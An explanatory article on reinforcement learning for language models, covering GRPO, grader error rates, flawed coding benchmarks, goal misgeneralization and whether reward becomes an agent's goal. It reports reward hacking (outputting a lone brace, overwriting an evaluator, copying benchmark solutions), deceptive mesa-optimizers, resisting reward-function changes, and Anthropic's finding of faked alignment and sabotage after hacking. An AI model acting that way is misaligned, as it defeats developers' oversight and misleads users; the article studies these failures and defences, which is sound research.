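The model learns from a question only if some of its eight answers pass and others fail. An answer is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one to pass, regardless of why it passed. Any reward that all eight answers earn cancels out, so the format reward stops affecting training once the model always follows the format.

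PPO, an older method, trains a second network as a value function, which predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This network is usually about as large as the language model. GRPO replaces it with the group mean, which is the model's average result on the question.

Two further terms limit each update. Let ρ be the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each answer, training maximizes

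min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β × (drift from a reference model).

The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a passing answer gets no additional credit once its probability has risen by 20%. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so training could change the model substantially.

### What takes the place of the world model

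A network that began by producing random text would never solve a competition problem, so every group of its answers would score zero and it would learn nothing. DeepSeek's starting model could already solve some problems, which the company credits to pretraining, the stage in which the model learned to predict text. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Ding says more generally that pretrained knowledge lets an agent explore more sensibly than it could from scratch.

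In this respect, pretraining resembles learning a world model. But for a model that only writes text, the next state is trivial to predict, because it is just the text so far plus the word the model adds. Pretraining mostly teaches the model which steps are worth writing. The resemblance is closer when the model works out what a program would print, because it is then predicting the result of an action.

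A programmed grader scores a language model's finished answers during training, and users normally run the model without the grader. PETS instead used its reward formula during planning, to score imagined states. Researchers could also change the reward in PETS and keep the same world model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the network that holds a language model's pretrained knowledge.

A programmed grader avoids one problem in the debate over hand-coded utility functions because it checks only the model's output. A rule that compares two written numbers works however the model represents numbers internally. This is enough if the designers want only a correct final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designers also want valid reasoning, the grader makes an error when it accepts a correct answer with faulty working.

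### Rules, models and rubrics

Even comparing two written answers is difficult for a programmed grader. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Four widely used rule-based checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of them were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on about half of the answer pairs. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

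One checker also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000, but only when the right answer was at least 10,000. Xin did not train any models with these checkers, and models don't produce all the rewrites equally often, so the percentages don't show how many correct answers a model would lose in training.

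In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested rule-based checkers on answers written by models. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average. The share was higher for stronger models, which could solve problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

A language model that compares the answer with the key can recognize correct answers in more forms than fixed rules can. Huang and colleagues had a small model review only the answers that the rules rejected. A model trained with this combined grader averaged 57.3% on a set of maths tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

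Huang and colleagues then trained the small checker to be more accurate. It improved on ordinary answers, but after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning the policy's reward jumped while its true accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had begun to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct. The untrained checker had similar flaws, and in direct tests it wrongly accepted symbols like this 24% of the time. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find those flaws.

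For tasks without a single right answer, developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written in words. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. A medical rubric might give points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Even when people write the criteria, the reward isn't fully hand-coded, because a model has to interpret them.

Gupta and Joshi collected these error rates:

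| Grader | Wrong answers it accepts | Correct answers it rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker, maths | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as checker, same maths test | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath reward model, maths | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak judge with medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge with science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |

For the rubrics, the percentages refer to verdicts on criteria, and a panel of stronger models supplied the correct verdicts. Only the first two rows can be compared directly. Rules tend to reject too much and language models tend to accept too much, except in the AceMath row. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model with the answer key did far better on an easier test. It made one mistake on 114 constructed maths cases, accepting an empty answer.

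Rubrics can also reward the wrong things. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of a policy's new points that a weak medical judge awarded by mistake rose from 39% to 65% during training. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good, so the coded reward still differed from the intended goal.

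### Which errors do damage

Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers a grader accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers it rejects. If the errors are random, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only this difference, J, pushes the model toward correct answers. On the same test, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based maths checker in the table and 0.50 for the language-model grader. Both would train the model toward correct answers, but the language-model grader would do so more slowly. At J = 0 the reward contains no information, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

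Models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

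Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it brought too little reward compared with the model's other answers.

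The group-relative update helps explain how a rare error can become common. Suppose a question is too hard for the model, so the model can learn from it only if the grader makes a mistake. Seven of the model's eight answers are wrong in ordinary ways, but the grader accepts the eighth, a lone opening brace. The brace gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the table, and the model becomes more likely to write it again.

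Some faulty graders do little harm. One team trained models on programming problems with tests that let some wrong programs pass. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems, and the errors did not grow over 800 steps. The models apparently found no general way to exploit the tests.

### When random rewards seem to work

A reward decided by a coin toss has J = 0, so a model trained on it should learn nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for wrong answers also helped. But Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

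The researchers' explanation involves clipping, which here stops an update from raising a word's probability by more than a fifth of its current value. A word with a probability of 90% never reaches that limit, because its probability can't exceed 100%, while a word with a probability of 1% has to stop at 1.2%. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a code-like style, which happens to work well on maths problems.

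Another explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random and wrong rewards made training unstable, and exactly reversed rewards quickly destroyed performance.

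Later work complicates both explanations. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that the training problems used in its experiments were new to Qwen2.5-Math because they aren't among the sources the model's developers list, though this argument relies on the list being complete.

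*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure abilities that a model has but doesn't reliably apply. One experiment replaced the questions with strings of random text. The effects of training differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Since the rewards were random, the difference must have come from what the instruction brought out in the model.

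Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a higher score after training is weak evidence that the grader was good. Developers can test a grader by comparing it with random rewards across several model families, using problems written after the models were trained.

### Faulty tests for code

A coding grader's tests can reject working programs and accept broken ones. OpenAI found both faults in two public benchmarks. Developers use these benchmarks to measure models, but they score code the same way a training grader does. In each task, a model gets a description of a problem in a real software project and has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

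OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed.
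- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

Three experts had already screened each of these 500 tasks for such faults in 2024. The audit covered only tasks that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

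Some models passed unfair tests because they had seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The engineers judged the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks to be tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

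The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It might do this with an incomplete solution, by guessing an unstated requirement, from memory, or by cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

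Deliberate attacks expose more weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a program that kept revising wrong solutions until one passed, and it succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Having a language model write better tests isn't a simple remedy, because 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote as repairs in the same study rejected the correct solution.

### Cheating after training

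METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were exploiting the scoring of its tasks. This makes the measurements ambiguous. For example, METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if those 15 count as successes, 45% if they count as failures, and 53% if the evaluators leave them out. Counting them as failures makes sense for someone who wants the work done properly. But the model might have been able to do some of them honestly, in which case 45% understates its ability. Leaving them out assumes they were about as hard as the rest, but models may well cheat more on tasks they can't otherwise do.

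Strictly speaking, a model that cheats in an evaluation or while working for a user is not reward hacking, because it receives no reward there. Training could have led to the cheating in two ways. The grader may have passed some cheating answers, so that the model learned to cheat, which would be reward hacking during training. Alternatively, the grader may never have passed a cheating answer, but training for results alone made the model pursue them by any means, including cheating in new situations. In that case no reward hacking took place, and closing loopholes in the grader would not have helped.

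When a language model cheats on a task, outsiders usually can't tell whether it learned to do so in training. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that worked only for the particular tests it had to pass, and that this behavior came from reward hacking during training. Some researchers call any cheating on a task "specification gaming" and keep "reward hacking" for cheating during training.

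### Making graders harder to exploit

One option for reducing reward hacking is to change the type of checker. Huang and colleagues found that checkers that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool than those that write out their reasoning first, perhaps because a misleading answer can influence the reasoning. A policy trained with one of the direct checkers showed no sign of reward hacking.

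Developers can also attack a grader themselves and train it on what they find. In one study, researchers searched for short strings that made a judge model approve wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong answers accepted fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses that occurred with the original judges did not recur. But a new search still found strings that worked on the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

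Occasionally using a more reliable grader has limited benefit. In the experiments with planted errors, using a perfect checker on every tenth step made an otherwise permanent plateau temporary. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

A third approach uses the model's internal activity to penalize shortcuts. When researchers let a small model, Phi-4-mini, overwrite the program that evaluated it, the model did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the coding problems properly. The researchers then identified a pattern in its internal activity that went with taking shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of answers that showed it. The share of problems solved rose to 12.0%, and the hacking rate fell to 24.9%, still about twice the share solved.

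Repairing the task is often simpler. Gupta and Joshi report that tightening the graders for a set of tool-using tasks cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of honest success. This result came from an evaluation, however, and only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well these defences would work on the largest models.

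The strictest graders available check formal proofs. A proof in the language Lean passes only if every step follows logically. But Lean checks the proof against the formal statement it is given, which may not match the intended problem. An audit of five collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that could not be proved.

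## The goals that trained agents acquire

A reward function scores behaviour during training, but the trained system also acts where nothing scores it. It may aim at reward itself in those situations. Someone could test this with the corridor robot, which gets +1 wherever it stands if a coin is wedged into the dock's electrical contact. A robot that aims at reward will wedge a coin into the contact when it can and lose interest in docking, while one that aims at docking will leave the coin alone and still drive into the dock after someone disconnects the contact.

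### The case against reward as a goal

AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that reinforcement learning won't usually produce reward optimizers like the coin-wedging agent. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, so earning a lot of reward isn't enough to make an agent a reward optimizer.

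Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't use a world model. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights θ after each action by

Δθ = αG∇log π(a|s).

Here α is the step size, G is the return that followed, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more likely in state s. The return makes the update larger or smaller, or reverses it, but the policy network doesn't have to compute the return or even receive it. The argument builds on this:

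1. Reward affects the network only by strengthening or weakening whatever produced the action.
2. When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, the computations behind the action are probably about trash, bins and the movement of its arm.
3. Training can strengthen a computation about reward only if the network already performs one. Early in training, the robot has no more reason to compute "this will bring reward" than "this will bring a blue wall into view", even if the bin stands in a blue room.
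4. The robot therefore acquires goals about trash first.
5. Once it understands that pressing a certain button would give it reward, it can also foresee that pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects trash. Its existing goals give it a reason not to press.

Turner answers two objections. The first is that some algorithms provably converge to the best policy for their reward, which would include pressing the button. Turner replies that the proofs assume the agent keeps trying every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the place that gives reward is also the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for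 passing on genes, but most people don't have that as their main goal.

These replies show that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Its likelihood depends mostly on the third step, an empirical claim about what a network computes before reinforcement learning starts. Turner also quotes a colleague's remark that complicates the fifth step: an agent might still want control of the button to stop people from using it to change its goals. The paperclip agent blocked an update to its reward function for the same reason.

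Turner also claims that reward doesn't represent how good an outcome is. His clearest example is reward shaping, since a bonus for approaching the dock helps the robot learn without implying that being nearer is good in itself. In a 2026 talk about natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes a conflict between two demands on reward. It has to be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, but it is also supposed to be what the agent fundamentally tries to achieve.

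### Agents that do search for reward

The argument is weaker for agents that plan. MuZero, for example, uses tree search to find actions with high predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would maximize its reward, but he doesn't expect this of a tree search that scores positions with a neural network. He suspects the key factor is how much of the agent's computation goes into searching while it acts.

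Predicted reward can differ from the reward signal, and this can affect whether the robot uses the coin. Suppose the corridor robot scores imagined steps with a reward model trained on the rewards it received. If a coin jammed the contact once during training, an accurate reward model predicts +1 for jamming it again, and the planner may choose that over a long drive. If that never happened, the choice depends on how the reward model generalises, and the model may well predict +1 for reaching the lamp. A robot that applies a coded formula for its own position to predicted states, as PETS would, gains no predicted reward from using the coin.

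A participant in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, argues that even a model-free method can produce a network that pursues reward. In the example, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and if someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. A recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, can learn a more general behavior if the levers swap during training. Even after its weights are fixed, it responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then switching to the other.

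A reward-maximizing agent should show the short delay if the levers are unreliable. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance of a recent swap is 1%. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 64:99 after three failures and 256:99 after four, and the agent should switch after the fourth because a swap is then more likely than not.

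The example shows that a model-free method can train a network to track reward and act on it. It is less clear whether this network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, and it never has to choose between the task and the reward.

Another participant, who had worked in cognitive neuroscience, expects any sufficiently capable planner to maximize reward unless its designers prevent it. People seem to contradict this view, because they plan with detailed models of the world yet sacrifice themselves for others and often say they would refuse a machine that simulated perfect happiness. The participant thinks people do pursue reward but estimate it badly, but doesn't know how anyone could test this explanation.

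### An objective inside the trained network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what training selects for and what the trained network itself pursues, if anything. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good network weights, but the resulting network may or may not be one.

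Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" comes from the Greek for "below"). In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and all the doors in training happen to be red. Later the doors are blue, and the maze contains red objects that aren't doors.

| Term | Meaning | In the maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base objective | What training selects for | Reward for reaching a door |
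| Mesa-objective | What the network's own search uses to score options | Perhaps "reach something red" |
| Behavioural objective | What the agent's behaviour appears to aim at | Whatever it heads for once the doors are blue |

A behavioural objective is essentially a learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that every system has one in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap can be said to have the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a woman who wants exactly what she does is the same kind of explanation. Hubinger and colleagues expect a behavioural objective to be informative mainly when the system uses search to produce its behaviour, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

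The distinction divides the designers' problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the designers want, and reward hacking is a failure to do this. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. It can fail even when the reward is perfect, since an agent rewarded for reaching doors could still learn to look for red things.

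People wrote MuZero's search algorithm, but a mesa-optimizer would have learned its own search without anyone intending it to. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a mesa-optimizer that understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to some other goal. Such a network would behave perfectly in training, so no one could detect the other goal from its training record.

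### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. One demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to get a coin. Getting the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. This reward was correct, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin.

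In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end. It could still dodge enemies, but it used that skill to move right. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which scored highly by circling, this agent lost reward under the reward function it was trained on.

A success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent heading for the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident. The paper suggests the remaining gap may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

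More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese spread over larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

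In another experiment, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Unlike the designers in Marklund and colleagues' example, the researchers had rewarded only the end, opening chests, but the agent also came to pursue the means, collecting keys.

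The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues checked both the policy and the value function that PPO trains with it. The predicted value was high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the predicted value peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

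The policy and the value function had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same rewards. If a planner had used that value function to choose actions, the agent might have stopped at the wall. So the goal an agent appears to pursue can depend on which learned part chooses its actions, even when the reward code and training levels are the same.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for a particular place, or that it is following a fixed table of moves with no destination. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 7% to one that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.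 The researchers stress that their experiments don't show mesa-optimization, because an agent can head for the wrong place without doing any internal search.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

The CoinRun researchers could identify the wrong goal only after watching their agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history.

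The agents saw images of random eight-by-eight mazes. Each maze contained a goal object, such as a red cross, and reaching it gave a reward of +1 and ended the run. Every other step gave a reward of −0.1, and runs lasted at most 200 steps. The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), for 12 objects in total.

Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each on a different object, for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. They trained another 190 agents with added distractor objects, which had no effect on the reward.

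For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if either. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing between two possible goals, so they could have behaved erratically.

For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and predicted the agent's choices from the differences between scores, using the formula that underlies reward models trained on human comparisons. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. In 89.73% of the test cases, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. An agent's 24 scores can therefore summarize most of what its 276 comparisons show.

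The agents had orderly preferences among objects they had never seen together, including some with unfamiliar colours and shapes. This counts against the expectation that an agent whose goal fails to generalise will act incoherently. But their preferences were orderly mainly among the objects they pursued, and agents with little variety in their training ignored most objects.

The preferences followed some patterns:

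- Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds.
- A feature that appeared in both stages gained strength and held back new preferences. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

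Agents don't always favour shape over colour. Even in these mazes, the agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The preference probably depends less on whether a feature is a shape or a colour than on how easily the network can detect it.

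### How the prediction works

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, simulates training without simulating any mazes. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its two features. By the same formula as before, with a value of 0 for reaching nothing, the probability that the agent reaches its goal is p = σ(v). Simulated training changes the feature values to increase

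J = p + τh(p),

where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when p is one half, and τ sets how much it counts. The slope of J with respect to v is proportional to 1 − τv, so training on a goal stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A table of numbers fitted to the experiments, the saliency matrix, determines how fast each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects another.

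A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces the main patterns. Let 1/τ be 1.5, let shapes gain value twice as fast as colours, and let all values start at 0.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training has to add only 1 more, with a third going to the value of red and two thirds to the value of crosses. The value of diamonds stays at 1 because no diamonds appear in the second stage. Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would pick the diamond σ(1 − 0.67) = 58% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching crosses.

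The real version has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. Brown and Young measured how far its predictions were from the agents' behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

| Method of prediction | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last stage of training only | 0.204 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
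| Full method | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last row is a lower limit on the error, since it uses the behaviour that the other methods try to predict. The history of training matters, but accounting for the order of the stages improves accuracy little on average. The full method predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. When Brown and Young fitted the numbers to one-stage training alone and then predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two stages, the error was 0.185, about half that of guessing.

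These results come from one learning algorithm, one type of network and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training and a single random seed per agent. The researchers also knew in advance which features could matter, because they had built every object from a colour and a shape, whereas nobody has a complete list of the relevant features for a household robot. Even so, the persistence of early goals is a reason for caution with language models, which are trained in several stages with different objectives.

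### Looking for the goal inside a policy

In a planning agent, engineers can identify the world model and the function that scores its predictions. A policy network without a planner doesn't have these labelled parts, but it may still contain a world model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can pursue many goals. Their agent receives a goal as an input, and the goal may require up to n sub-goals in sequence. It must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment must be fully observable, and every state must be reachable from every other. Anyone can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error of the estimate is at most

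√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses goals that let the agent choose between two outcomes. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels sometimes slip. Someone can ask it to make ten moves with either at most two slips or at least three. A competent robot will choose the likelier outcome. By shifting the dividing line until the robot's choice changes, the questioner can learn roughly how often the wheels slip without watching them.

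If a transition has a probability of one half, the estimate recovered from a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 is off by at most 0.1. At depth 201, the maximum error falls to 0.05. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the maximum error at depth 51 is about 0.14. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the proof's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

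The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action. Their choices contain no information about the transition probabilities, so they don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues also note that the theorem shows only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, which never received a goal as an input and may have learned little beyond how to run right safely.

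An observer who knows only the agent's policy can use neither the method nor inverse reinforcement learning, because the method needs the agent's goals to recover a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning needs a world model to recover a goal.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers trained probes, small models that detect a particular concept in a network's activity, and found internal plans that predicted the long-term effects of the agent's actions. Altering these plans changed the agent's behaviour, which showed that the agent was using them to choose its actions.

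The planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards in parallel. It emerged during training alongside the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. This is evidence that model-free training can produce something like the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described. It also weakens any argument that assumes a sharp distinction between planners and other policies.

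A probe may reveal a network's plan, such as which way a box will go, without revealing the goal that makes the network prefer that route. Brown and Young mention a study by Mini and colleagues that found circuits tied to motivation inside a maze-solving network. Brown and Young's own feature values predict what an agent will choose, but they come from a model of its behaviour, not from examining its network. In CoinRun, the value function and the policy corresponded to different goals. There is evidence for internal plans and for parts that influence what an agent pursues, but much less for a single replaceable part that holds the goal. Designers who want such an agent to do something else generally have to train it again.

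### Language models that know about reward

Turner no longer endorses one of his original arguments as applied to language models. In a later essay, he admits he overlooked pretraining, which teaches a model what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. The model may therefore already have a computation such as "this will score well" that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He also worries that models learn from human writing that clever AI systems seek reward, and then seek it themselves.

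He still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer. He thinks the models that developers see cheating have almost always found an unintended solution, such as typing in the expected test results, rather than pursued the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

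When a model leaves its reward function alone, that is weak evidence about its motives. The model might not care about reward, might not notice the opportunity, or might expect people to notice the change. A written remark such as "this should get a higher reward" is also inconclusive. Turner points out that it could be a loose way of talking about doing well, a phrase copied from human writing, or a means to some other goal.

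He proposes a stricter test, in which a model chooses between a higher reward signal and a completed task. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose the signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without being told to maximize reward, and also try to influence the signal itself. In August 2026, METR concluded that OpenAI's agents in a security incident that July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation scored them. This could mean that they valued the score or only that they wanted to pass.

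The most direct evidence that the same reward can produce different dispositions comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that had graders it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no grader had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the research project's own.

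The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that presented cheating on these tasks as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The graders and the rewarded behaviour were the same both times, so the difference must have come from what cheating meant in each context.

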